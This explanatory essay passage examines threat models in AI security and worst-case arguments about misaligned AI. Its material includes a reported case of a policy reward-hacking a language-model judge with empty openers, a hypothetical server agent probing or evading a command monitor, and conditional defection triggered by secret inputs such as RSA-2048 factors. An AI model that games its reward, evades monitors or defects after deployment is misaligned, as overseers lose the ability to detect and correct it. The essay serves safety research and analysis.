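Whether attackers have the access that papers assume is partly a factual question. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) investigated it by giving an anonymous 43-question survey to 271 people who work with AI in industry and comparing the answers with what the six most studied attacks require. Poisoning interferes with training to make a model worse, and a backdoor attack does so to plant a hidden trigger. Evasion uses adversarial examples. The other three attacks copy the model, reveal whether a given record was in its training data, or infer sensitive attributes of that data.

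All six applied in practice, but the researchers still concluded that academic threat models tend to give the attacker too much power. Papers on poisoning assume that the attacker can alter a larger share of the training data than companies expose. Papers on evasion without inside knowledge assume more queries than companies allow. Outsiders generally either could query a model and see its outputs or had no access at all.

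This result gives only limited support for dismissing the attacks. Some need few queries, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that attackers can exploit the weaknesses and that defences are necessary. They also acknowledge that their results cover access open to the public, so the real exposure may be larger. An employee, or an AI system that a company runs on its own network, may have access that the outsiders in the survey lacked.

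The survey also measured access, not how often anyone uses it. Slides for a 2024 talk on the work, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, list three reasons practitioners gave in an earlier survey for considering evasion irrelevant: they controlled access to their data, the attack made no sense for their product, or they doubted there was an attacker. The last reason concerns motive, so counting permitted queries cannot confirm it.

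### Defences that have to be almost perfect

Generous assumptions about attackers also affect which defences researchers develop. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that the field judges attacks leniently and defences harshly. A new defence has to protect a model without help from a surrounding system, against an attacker who knows how the defence works and can query the model freely. It also has to withstand future attacks, so it must be almost perfect.

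This way of judging a defence leaves out ordinary security measures such as passwords, logs and query limits. Eykholt and colleagues examined the 31 defences against evasion in a widely available IBM toolbox and found that each either modifies the model or filters its inputs.

Their main example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to read a patient's file unnoticed and makes other requests as cover. The attack assumes white-box access to the detection software, which medical staff would be unlikely to have, and knowledge of who else has opened which files. An average week has 82,498 such accesses, and even the partial-knowledge version of the attack requires accurate knowledge of 30% of them, or about 24,700. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140. Someone in the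 IT department might know the rest, but that person could bypass the detector.

Real attackers also have to explore a system before they can exploit it, and this exploration tends to be easy to notice. Eykholt and colleagues report that simple checks for unusual patterns of queries can stop existing attacks before they start. Such checks don't need to be perfect if they give the defender time to respond.

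Researchers have good reason for the harsh standard, though, because later attacks broke so many defences that had looked strong when first published. An anonymous reviewer of the 2022 paper suggested that it is reasonable to design a defence for attackers who can only query a model, but unreasonable to rely on one that works only while attackers don't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted the distinction but maintained that defences against less knowledgeable attackers deserve study.

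### How the two complaints bear on a capable AI system

According to the 2018 critique, the attack set is too small, while later critics say that papers overstate the attacker's knowledge, effort or motive. Both can be right about the same attack. For example, a phisher who deletes a logo makes a change far outside the usual perturbation budgets, without computing a gradient.

But they have different consequences for an argument about AI. Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its servers, and a second model, the monitor, reviews each command and blocks harmful ones. The company tests the monitor on slightly reworded versions of known harmful commands, and the monitor catches them all. The 2018 critique would count against this test, because a misaligned agent wouldn't have to start from any of those commands. It could write a new program or spread the harm over a hundred innocent-looking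 steps. The worst case is therefore at least as bad as the test suggests, and probably worse.

Now suppose someone argues that the agent is bound to get a harmful command through, because the monitor must have a blind spot somewhere. Say that it misses one harmful command in 10,000 and that the agent can't tell which. If the agent could make 10,000 independent attempts without consequences, its chance of getting at least one through would be

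$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%$$

If the company shuts the agent down after the first blocked command, the chance is 0.01%, even though the monitor has the same blind spot. White-box access to the monitor could reverse the result again, since the agent might then work out which command would pass before issuing any. The later critics' complaint can therefore shrink the worst case, but only if the agent actually lacks that knowledge or can't keep trying after a blocked command.

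The observation that attackers prefer simple methods doesn't make the worst case less severe, just as a self-driving car is no safer because a stop sign is easy to knock over.

### Human attackers in 2026

Most of the evidence for the second complaint dates from 2021 to 2023, when a skilled attack still took a skilled person's time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre later forecast that AI tools would enable more governments and other groups to break into computer systems by 2027. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of early November 2026, experts had seen a surge in the discovery of software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation.

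Three weeks later, the agency described such a rise in attacks. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, addressed attackers' use of AI agents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had observed the increase since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, many originally written to test defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Compared with people working without them, these tools were faster, searched exhaustively, learned from failures at once and cost little to run. But the NCSC also wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

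These attacks targeted organisations' ordinary computer systems, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks on machine learning models, but they do suggest that real attackers still prefer simple methods. Attackers' motives don't seem to have changed much either. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

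The argument from effort has weakened considerably because AI agents lower C in the inequality above, which makes some attacks worthwhile that previously were not. Suppose an attack earns £1,000 when it works and works on one target in 200, so each attempt is worth £5 on average. Nobody would pay a skilled person to spend an afternoon on each target, but an agent that costs £1 per target makes a profit. An unprotected key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but the NCSC now warns that an attacker can find it in minutes. In 2022, endless patience was an assumption that academics made about attackers for convenience, but it now fairly describes some of the software in use.

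Eykholt and colleagues' point about conspicuous exploration has held up better so far. The NCSC describes the automated tools as noisy and easy to detect, but says future ones may do more to avoid detection. Skill also remains relevant. In another post, quoted by The Record, the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, attributed the growing risk of exploitation at scale to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals".

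The finding that attacks are not novel may soon be out of date. On 1 December, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the post followed a test by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, in which two AI models solved the institute's hardest hacking exercise. The designers had not planted a flaw in the exercise. The test does not show that criminals are using models this way, but an attacker with access to such a model may no longer need to depend on familiar weaknesses.

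## How to state a worst-case argument about a misaligned system so that the critique can be tested on it

One complaint is that researchers make attackers too weak, and the other is that they make them too strong. Both are complaints about a threat model. Worst-case arguments about misaligned AI often come without one, which makes it hard to tell whether either complaint applies. Four questions supply what is missing:

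1. What does the searching?
2. What does the search attack?
3. What is the attack set?
4. What evidence is there that the search happens?

The first question uses "what" instead of "who" because the searcher may be a training algorithm with no motive. The last question is there because an argument can describe a devastating search that nothing carries out.

People often conflate three arguments that imply different answers to these questions. The proxy argument is that strong optimisation of a flawed proxy finds the proxy's errors. The rare-input argument is that a system may behave well on almost all inputs and still pursue a harmful goal on some unusual one. The safeguard argument is that a misaligned system will itself look for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to contain it.

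### A stop sign and a language-model judge

In the stop-sign story, a vandal does the searching and the target is a car's image classifier. Most defence papers limit the attack set to small changes to a given sign, and Gilmer and colleagues found no evidence that anyone searches for such changes. People do knock signs over, but that changes the target as well as the attack set. A classifier that reports no stop sign when a bag covers the sign is right about the picture, so the weak point is the car's reliance on signs.

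Reinforcement learning of language models provides a comparison. A model called the policy produces responses, a scorer rates them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a second language model as the scorer. This judge was given a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and output yes or no as its verdict on whether the response matched the reference. The reward was 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

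One of their training runs collapsed. The policy stopped solving problems and produced only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the same time, the KL divergence surged, which here measures how far the policy had moved from its starting model.

| Question | Stop sign | Policy trained against a judge |
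|---|---|---|
| What does the searching? | A vandal who wants a crash | A training algorithm with no motive |
| What does the search attack? | The car's sign classifier | The judge |
| What is the attack set? | In the papers, small changes to one sign | Any response the policy can learn to produce |
| What evidence is there that the search happens? | None for small changes | The search ran and found errors |

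The complaint about perturbation budgets does not apply to the second case, because "Solution" is not a slightly altered correct answer and nothing in the training required it to be. The argument from effort also fails, because the developers' ordinary training already included the search, and the empty opener was easier to produce than a solution.

Other judges made similar errors when Zhao and colleagues tested them with ten such empty responses. GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone up to 35% of the time, and one specialised judge accepted a single blank space on 66.8% of a set of mathematics problems. Others did much better. On one mixed set of questions, Claude 4 accepted none of the ten responses more than 4.1% of the time.

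Zhao and colleagues then retrained judges on the original 160,000 examples plus 20,000 new ones, each consisting of the first sentence of a model's solution, labeled "no". The retrained judges rejected nearly all of the ten empty responses, none of which was in the new training data, although the larger judge still accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time on one set. This is good evidence that the repair carries over to similar tricks. But testing a fixed list of ten responses involves no search for new ones. The test is therefore the easier game, in which the attacker moves first, and a fresh training run against the new judge might settle on a response that is not on the list.

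The damage in this case was a useless model, which the developers noticed. The case shows that a search without a motive can find a proxy's errors, but it gives no reason to think those errors will be catastrophic.

### Strong search over a flawed proxy

Suppose a hospital asks a planning program to cut its average recorded waiting time. Hiring nurses would cut it by a fifth. Recording patients only once a doctor is free would cut it almost to zero, though patients would wait as long as before or longer. Cutting off the oxygen supply would be far worse for the patients, but it wouldn't improve the record, so only an enemy would do it. The program will hire nurses if it considers only staffing plans, and delay recording patients if it considers every option.

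In symbols, let A be the attack set, r̂ the proxy and r\* what people really want. The proxy argument concerns the real value of the option that scores best on the proxy, while an enemy would look for the option with the lowest real value:

$$r^*(\hat{x}),\ \text{ where } \hat{x}=\arg\max_{x\in A}\hat r(x) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \min_{x\in A} r^*(x)$$

The standard attack on an image classifier belongs on the right because it maximises the loss directly, while the policy in Zhao's experiment belongs on the left. Calling both "worst-case" hides this difference, which affects how much harm to expect.

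Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to the right-hand quantity as a measure of misalignment for this reason. They compare misalignment to people cutting down a rainforest, which is a catastrophe for the animals but arguably much less bad than deliberately torturing them. They propose measuring harm between the value of the future if nobody deploys the system and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. If these values are 100 and 10, a system that leads to a future worth 55 has undone half of what made the present better than an arbitrary state of the world.

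The mathematician Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) gives two small examples of why a harder search is more likely to land on an error. A number drawn from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, the chance of being beyond 4 in either direction.) If we draw a million numbers and keep the largest, the chance that it doesn't exceed 4 is less than one in ten trillion, because about 32 of the million exceed 4 on average. If exceeding 4 stands for exploiting an error in the proxy, selecting the largest number turns a negligible risk into a near certainty.

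The other example shows that an error in the proxy that barely affects a weak search can reverse the result of a strong one. A search draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the winner may be near 0 or near 1, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 barely changes the odds. With a million, the winner is almost certainly very close to 1, but the same change would make it almost certainly very close to 0. Garrabrant adds that this doesn't depend on an adversary, and that any optimisation distorts small probabilities in this way.

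However, a search can amplify only what is already in its attack set. Garrabrant's post opens with the number 82,000, which is written with only 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. Nobody knows of a number above 1 that does the same in every base from 2 to 6, and a heuristic calculation suggests that there isn't one. A reviewer objected that this example works against the post's conclusion, because if no such number exists, a superintelligence won't find one either. The reviewer is right, which is why we need to ask separately what the attack set contains. The bell-curve example assumes draws with no upper limit. If every option scored below 4, a million draws would be as safe as one.

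The most developed formal version is *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). In its model, a designer's real preferences are too complex to write down, so an agent with full knowledge of its environment maximises a proxy that depends only on outcomes. The three researchers prove that, under certain conditions, almost any such proxy leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. To prevent this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences.

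Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. A humanoid robot with random control software falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises a random score rearranges the world into something nobody wanted. The danger in this model therefore comes entirely from the search. The researchers also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The proof can't establish that real systems meet its conditions. It also assumes that the proxy stays fixed, which was a main point of dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

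The parts of the proxy argument are fairly clear. The searcher is whatever does the optimising, the target is the proxy, and the attack set is every option the optimiser can consider and carry out. The evidence that a search takes place is strong for training, where developers run it on purpose, but weaker for a finished system, because a trained model may not search over plans at all.

### A malign failure on a rare input

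Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, made the rare-input argument in February 2018. He argued that good average performance on the training data isn't enough, because a powerful system that failed catastrophically might quickly do irreversible damage. He called the difficulty of improving worst-case behaviour one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built by ordinary machine learning might be impossible.

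He then narrowed the problem by dividing failures into two kinds. In a benign failure, the system meets something new, doesn't know how to handle it and performs badly. In a malign failure, it keeps acting competently but pursues an unintended goal. The agent that maintains a company's servers could fail in either way. If it issues garbled commands because a log file is in an unfamiliar format, the failure is benign, even if the commands take the website down. If it learns from a log entry that the monitor is offline and uses the opportunity to copy the administrators' passwords, the failure is malign.

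Benign failures can still do harm. Christiano wrote that an outside attacker can exploit them, and that when the stakes are high enough they could even threaten human survival, as human incompetence can. But he thought eliminating them in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. Malign failures seemed to him less likely, and perhaps avoidable on every input.

By this definition, a classifier that misclassifies a stop sign fails benignly, even if a vandal designed the input. Nearly all the research that Gilmer and colleagues criticised is about benign failures. It shows that networks give wrong answers on designed inputs, but the rare-input argument also depends on the claim that a network might switch to competently pursuing a different goal.

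*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes poor execution of a task from successful optimisation of the wrong criterion. It also cautions that investigators have to trace an observed failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some interaction among them, rather than automatically blaming the objective.

Christiano admitted that his line between the two kinds of failure is sometimes blurred. Suppose a program predicts what a person prefers, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slight error in the prediction is only incompetence, but the search will apply all its competence to exploiting that error. Here the malign failure comes from optimizing a flawed proxy, which is one reason people confuse the proxy argument with the rare-input argument. Christiano hoped the line would be sharper for systems that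 aim to accept human correction, a property alignment researchers call corrigibility, but he said this hope was highly speculative.

In the plain version of the rare-input argument, the system meets one situation after another, and eventually one of them triggers the failure. The target is the system's own behaviour, and the attack set is every situation it could meet. Because nothing searches that set for the bad situation, how often it comes up matters as much as whether it exists.

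Developers can train their own adversary to search for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour. Christiano worried that such a search soon runs into diminishing returns. In his hypothetical example, finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so a search a thousand times as long would find only about ten more failures, while the world, which is far more complex than any test, would keep producing new ones. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a team of testers as a process that has some probability of generating a catastrophic input. A team that found nothing may still have had a small chance of finding such an input, and an estimate of that chance would be more informative than the empty result.

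One of Christiano's reasons for hope is that malign failures require intelligence, which a system trained by gradient descent develops only because it improves performance on the training data. The machinery that carries out a harmful plan must therefore do some work during training, where people can inspect it. A commenter thought this assumed that systems don't generalise beyond their training. Christiano replied that it assumes only that the intelligent parts do something in training. No similar argument covers benign failures, because a network can give a wrong answer without any hidden skill.

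### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Later in 2018, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about these questions in the comments on a summary of Christiano's research agenda. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) reproduces the central passage. Yudkowsky expected that gradient descent would always leave "weird squiggles" in a learned function, and that no physically possible amount of computing power would remove them. He compared them to the squiggles that adversarial examples expose in image classifiers. Adversarial examples are inputs that look typical of the training data but that the classifier does not label as people intended.

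Yudkowsky didn't expect Goodfellow in particular to have found a competitive form of supervised learning without such squiggles by the time anyone was building general AI, though he would have recommended giving Goodfellow $1 billion if Goodfellow thought he could use it. Yudkowsky did use adversarial examples as evidence about advanced AI, to show that a learned function has errors that a search can find. In his argument, the AI system itself does the searching. He wrote that the system subjects itself to powerful optimisation, which produces unusual inputs, because any output that achieves a goal is strange compared with a random one.

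Christiano granted much of this. He agreed that if developers train on normal inputs and then use powerful optimisation to generate strange ones, there is no reason to expect good performance on the strange ones. But he answered that developers would then train the system on exactly the strange inputs it was generating, and do so again as those inputs changed. Zhao and colleagues used a less direct repair, training the new judges on similar responses rather than on the openers that the policy had produced.

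The guarantee Christiano had in mind limits the total shortfall over time. For example, if a system makes at most 1,000 mistakes however long it runs, its error rate is at most 0.1% over a million decisions and 0.0001% over a billion. That is excellent for most purposes, but it doesn't help if one of the mistakes is to dismantle the mechanism that corrects mistakes. Christiano called this the harder problem.

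For that problem, Christiano relied on a different property. The system only has to avoid failing irrecoverably, not reproduce every detail of what people want, and it can leave a wide safety margin around anything that might be irreversible. The server agent could refuse to touch backups or access controls without approval. It would also refuse many harmless commands, but nobody would need to find the exact boundary between harmless and disastrous. Christiano's hope depended on a model being able to do its task and keep the margin without much extra difficulty, and on developers being able to train for this. He complained that Yudkowsky wasn't engaging with this argument.

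Another participant in the thread wrote down an objective that captures the proposal. Let π be the system's policy, which gives its probabilities of taking each action a after an observation o. Let p be the distribution of observations, f a score for ordinary performance and c a score for catastrophe:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p,\ a\sim\pi(o)}\big[f(o,a)\big]-\max_{o\in O}\,c\big(o,\pi(o)\big)$$

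The first term is an average and the second a maximum over the whole set O of possible observations. Suppose f runs from 0 to 1 and c from 0 to 100. One system averages 0.99 on f but has a catastrophe score of 100 on a single observation that comes up once in a trillion. Its value is 0.99 − 100 = −99.01. A second system averages only 0.90 on f, but its catastrophe score never exceeds 0.1, so its value is 0.90 − 0.1 = 0.80. If the second term were also an average, the rare catastrophe would lower the first system's value by only 0.0000000001, and that system would rank well above the second.

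The objective from the thread takes the maximum outside the average, rather than inside it as the usual robustness score for image classifiers does, and has no starting input or perturbation budget. One observation can therefore determine its value. Ordinary mistakes don't dominate it, because c is large only for catastrophes.

An objective that takes the maximum over all possible observations avoids the 2018 complaint that the attack set is too small, but it is open to the complaint that the set is too large. For example, a system might turn malign only on seeing one particular random password of 100 digits. The objective penalizes that system in full, although the password would never turn up by accident and no tester or attacker without it would have a realistic chance of guessing it. A worst-case argument needs a reachable situation, so anyone basing one on this objective has to say which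 observations something could really produce.

The participant who proposed the formula did so partly to criticise it, because many good outcomes don't divide into separate decisions that one can score and add up. For example, one wrong character can ruin a program, and several copies of a system may have to make matching choices. If the task is as large as preventing a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe involves all of the system's reasoning. Christiano answered that the maximum was never supposed to fix such problems. It keeps the weights manageable, whereas an average alone would have to give enormous weight to a few decisions. He said that making a system predictable was a separate problem, like making it good at chess.

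By Christiano's account, he saw more than a one-in-three chance that alignment would keep working as AI systems grow, while Yudkowsky put the chance under 10%. On adversarial examples, Christiano guessed that classifying every altered picture correctly needs a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that adversarial training would probably work given enough of both. Looking back in 2024, Davis thought later experiments hinted that Christiano was right.

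A commenter on Davis's post raised two questions that the experiments leave open. Adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for each result, and for pictures the perturbation budget supplies both. If the attacker is a superintelligence optimising the universe, must the list include everything? And if people have to label the results, might adversarial examples fool them too? These objections apply to Christiano's remedy for the proxy argument. They have less force against his wide margin, which requires people to recognise possible disasters but not to rank every state of the world correctly.

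### A system that looks for weaknesses in its safeguards

Ben Pace set out the safeguard argument in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) using a bridge analogy. An ordinary bridge with a flaw may fall down, but Pace imagines one that looks for its own flaws, hides them until it can bring itself down all at once, and then destroys all the other bridges. In this argument, the misaligned system searches for attacks on the monitors, tests and people that constrain it, and the attack set is whatever it can do.

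The difference affects which improvements count. Pace compares the developers to prison staff who put inmates to work. If the staff start watching office block 17, the work there improves, but the prison may be no more secure, because inmates who were digging a tunnel there move to block 18. If inmates misbehaved at random, watching half the buildings would catch about half of the misbehaviour.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) applies the same distinction to training, where confusing the two is easier. (Shlegeris had caught himself doing so a few days earlier.) A misaligned AI may be trying to defeat its overseers. The training algorithm that produced it is not trying to produce a misaligned AI. If half the systems that training might find are aligned, then there is a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. The overall risk is therefore a product of two factors that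 behave very differently:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{defeats safeguards}\mid\text{misaligned})$$

Suppose training has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned system, and the safeguards have ten holes. A change to training that prevents nine in ten of the misaligned outcomes lowers that chance to about 1%, and the total risk falls by the same proportion. Closing nine of the ten holes may not lower the chance that a misaligned system gets past the safeguards, if the system can find the tenth. Whether it can depends on what it knows and how many attempts it gets, as in the case of the agent that loses its job after one blocked command.

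Disagreement about the safeguard argument is often about which factor matters. In a debate that Pace quotes, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote that designers would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way to add new terms to an objective when bad behaviour appeared. That is a sensible reply if the bad behaviour is an accident. Pace answered that when the problem is an intruder in a government computer system, the intruder is already inside and acting by the time anyone notices.

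A commenter gave a more exact version, in which no strong adversary is yet working against a detector while it checks for signs of misalignment. A random failure may occur and then become an adversary that is hard to correct. On this view, developers need very low failure rates without an attack, not a detector that can withstand any attack. That fits Shlegeris's first factor and makes the safeguard argument less demanding than it is usually presented to be.

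The critique holds only if the system isn't already acting against the detector. The Alignment Research Center notes that a malign system might have an incentive to appear benign in training so that it can do harm later. Such a system would also try to defeat the tests. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares AI safety to computer security but focuses on designing the AI so that it doesn't become an adversary in the first place.

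All of this assumes a system with a goal worth hiding, and whether training produces such systems is the most disputed part of the safeguard argument. Adversarial examples cannot settle that question, because a classifier's errors don't show whether it has goals or what they are.

### The victim in one step and the attacker in the next

A common mistake is to switch the network's role from target to attacker halfway through the argument. A careless version of the case for AI risk goes like this: neural networks fail badly when an optimiser attacks them; a superintelligent network would be a very powerful optimiser; therefore it would fail catastrophically. The first step is about a network under attack by another optimiser, while the second is about a network that does the optimising itself. The fact that a network is easy to fool is no evidence that it would be good at fooling others. If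 anything, it helps the overseers of a misaligned system, because they can show it false opportunities and watch what it does.

Naming both the attacker and its target fixes this. In Zhao's experiment the policy's training attacked the judge, and in the server example the agent may attack the monitor. Research on adversarial examples is then relevant, because the judge and the monitor are neural networks under attack, like the image classifier. One system can contain both attacker and target, as in Yudkowsky's comment, where the part that generates plans searches over the part that evaluates them. Even then, the evidence about classifiers applies only to the evaluator, and the argument must separately establish how strong the search is.

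Sceptics can make the same mistake. Barnett and colleagues object that nothing would select a future system's inputs adversarially. This is a fair challenge to an argument in which the AI is the system under attack. It doesn't apply to the safeguard argument, in which the AI selects its own actions and the monitor receives the results as inputs.

The usual defence of worst-case arguments is that a misaligned system's search has no perturbation budget. Whether this defence is relevant also depends on who is searching. It is relevant to the safeguard argument, and to the proxy argument when the AI does its own optimising. It doesn't apply to the plain rare-input argument, because there the system isn't searching for anything. Someone who makes that argument has to show instead that the dangerous input could arise, and how often.

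## Using an imagined attacker to measure reliability when no attacker exists

In the plain version of the rare-input argument, nothing searches for the input that would make the system fail. Researchers still test such systems by attacking them, and they defend this by saying the attacker is only a way to measure reliability. Car makers similarly learn about accidents by crashing cars into concrete blocks, although hardly anyone drives into one on purpose. If this defence holds, it doesn't matter that real attackers behave differently from the ones in papers, as long as researchers make no claims there about real attackers.

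### Three reasons to attack a model

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for measuring how a model performs under attack. The first is security, since somebody may benefit from making the model fail. The second is to estimate how badly a model could do in an environment whose randomness is hard to predict. The third is to compare models with people. On some tasks, models match people on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can reduce the models' accuracy to the level of random guessing with changes that a person would barely notice. This suggests that models make decisions in a fundamentally different way from people.

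Security is the only motive for testing adversarial robustness that requires a real attacker. Carlini and colleagues concede that altered road signs may matter little in practice, because few people would gain financially from harming self-driving cars. But they want a threat model whatever the motive, because a claim of robustness that doesn't specify the permitted attacks is either impossible or trivial to refute. The motive also affects what a test should assume about the attacker. A test of a spam filter can assume that spammers have no access to the model, but that assumption isn't useful when testing the worst case for a car's vision system.

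Olsson made a similar distinction in March 2019, in *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, and remarked that machine learning experts usually understand it but journalists and policy people often miss it. The weakness of image classifiers is an unsolved research problem whether or not anyone would exploit it. This distinction answers the objection that such research is pointless without a plausible attacker, but it doesn't show that the results measure reliability, which requires a separate argument.

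### A failure once in a billion runs

That argument starts from how little random testing can find. In the example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion runs. For N independent runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{N}$$

If a system fails on average once in a billion runs, a test of a million runs has about a 99.9% chance of finding no failures, which is the same result a system that never fails would produce. A tester would need about three billion runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But a service that uses the system to handle a billion requests a day would have a 63% chance of at least one failure on its first day.

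Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, approached the problem from the other end and asked what a perfect record shows about future use. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. After m tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million tests without a failure, the formula gives a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next million uses. Lowering that chance to 1% requires about 99 tests for every use. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, and a developer with good reason to expect a low failure rate could use fewer tests. The formula also assumes that the situations in testing and in use come from the same distribution.

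An attacker can search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary deliberately tries to make a system misbehave and can't, this is strong evidence that no unforeseen randomness will make it misbehave either. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini made the stronger claim that if chance alone could produce the failure, the adversary would have succeeded. He gave the example of a model that might happen to discover how to deceive its user, and argued that if someone trying to make this happen can't do it, it won't happen by accident.

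### When a failed attack is reassuring

Carlini's inference is sound provided that the attack set contains every situation chance could produce and the search would find a failure in that set if there were one.

A norm ball doesn't meet the condition on coverage. Snow on a stop sign changes the picture by far more than 8/255, so a classifier could withstand every attack within that budget and still misread snow-covered signs. This happened with the handwritten-digit classifier that withstood every known attack inside its norm ball but not randomly drawn lines. The 2018 critique therefore still applies, in a changed form, when the attacker is only a measuring device. The attacker can be entirely unrealistic, but the attack set has to include the realistic inputs.

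Carlini and colleagues make a more modest claim about small-change attacks. They agree that a model can withstand these attacks and still fail against realistic ones, but they think a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. On this view, the test can show that a model is unreliable but not that it is reliable.

How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to find a dangerous input if one existed. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists. If the search would find an existing one 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%.

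Testers can easily overestimate the strength of a search. A defence may distort a model's gradients so that an attack that follows them misses failures, even though the model has as many as before. Carlini and colleagues therefore give little weight to any test that doesn't use adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence. In his talk, Carlini described a published defence whose accuracy rose from 92% to almost 100% under its authors' own attack. He changed one character of the code, which reversed the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%. Many evaluations of defences still lacked rigour in 2025, according to Rando and colleagues.

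Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. No one can write down a function that equals 1 whenever a reply explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Text also consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't adjust it slightly in the direction of a gradient, as they can with a pixel. A failed attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works than a failed attack on an image classifier.

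### What a successful attack proves

Finding a failure proves that it can happen, but not that it is likely. Suppose one input in 10²⁰ makes a system fail, and the system handles a billion random inputs a day for a thousand years. The chance that it would receive even one bad input is about 0.0004%. But an attacker might find one by computing a single gradient, as Goodfellow's one-step example showed, so the flaw is serious only if something is looking for it.

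Ordinary circumstances can also make a flaw more likely to appear, even when no attacker is searching for it. Suppose the agent maintaining a company's servers misbehaves only when the monitor and the backup system are both offline. A power cut takes down both at once. If each is down one day in 1,000, a tester who assumed that they fail independently would expect both to be down one day in a million, and would badly underestimate the danger.

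So an imagined attacker can make a system look much less reliable than it is. Barnett and colleagues object that a future system may face no adversary choosing its inputs. This objection is strongest against arguments that go straight from a successful jailbreak to a probable disaster. In a related warning, Carlini told alignment researchers to choose a problem that doesn't also require solving adversarial examples, because over nine thousand papers had made very limited progress on them.

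### Inputs that the tester cannot construct

An attack can also miss a failure that is likely to happen. The standard example, which Hubinger takes from Christiano, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. It was part of a public challenge, and nobody has published the primes. Imagine a model that behaves well until its input contains them, and then acts against its operators. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but a tester who wanted to trigger this malign failure would have to factor the number. White-box access wouldn't help, because the tester could understand the rule perfectly and still be unable to write the input. Once somebody publishes the primes, the deployed model may read them and fail.

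Hubinger calls this conditional defection. The model can use any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy, cryptographic or not. A model trained on web pages might use the date as a sign that training is over. Testers can fake a date, but they may not be able to fake everything else that would have happened by then. A model could even wait for something that nobody knows to be possible, in which case testers couldn't prove that a triggering input exists.

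If a model can't tell testing from use, it has to gamble. Hubinger considers one that misbehaves at random and cares only about doing so at least once after deployment. Let p be its chance of behaving well on each occasion, and suppose that any misbehaviour in the m tests gets it caught. Its chance of success over n uses is

$$p^{m}\,(1-p^{n})$$

Its best chance is 25% with as many tests as uses, and about 0.4% with 100 tests for every use. Ordinary testing can therefore limit even deliberate misbehaviour, if the model can't tell testing from use. Hubinger thinks this would be hard to guarantee, especially if the model is looking for differences.

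### Searching over descriptions

Christiano responded to the RSA problem by making the adversary's job easier. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe a dangerous input instead of producing it. Anyone can write "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. An overseer, possibly a person with AI assistance, then judges how the model would behave on such a text, and training penalises the model if the overseer judges that it would behave badly.

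The descriptions need some restriction. "An input that makes the model want to kill everyone" would condemn any model, because it assumes the result. Christiano's version excludes such descriptions. Hubinger instead weights each description α by the probability that a real input will fit it:

$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\ P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha)$$

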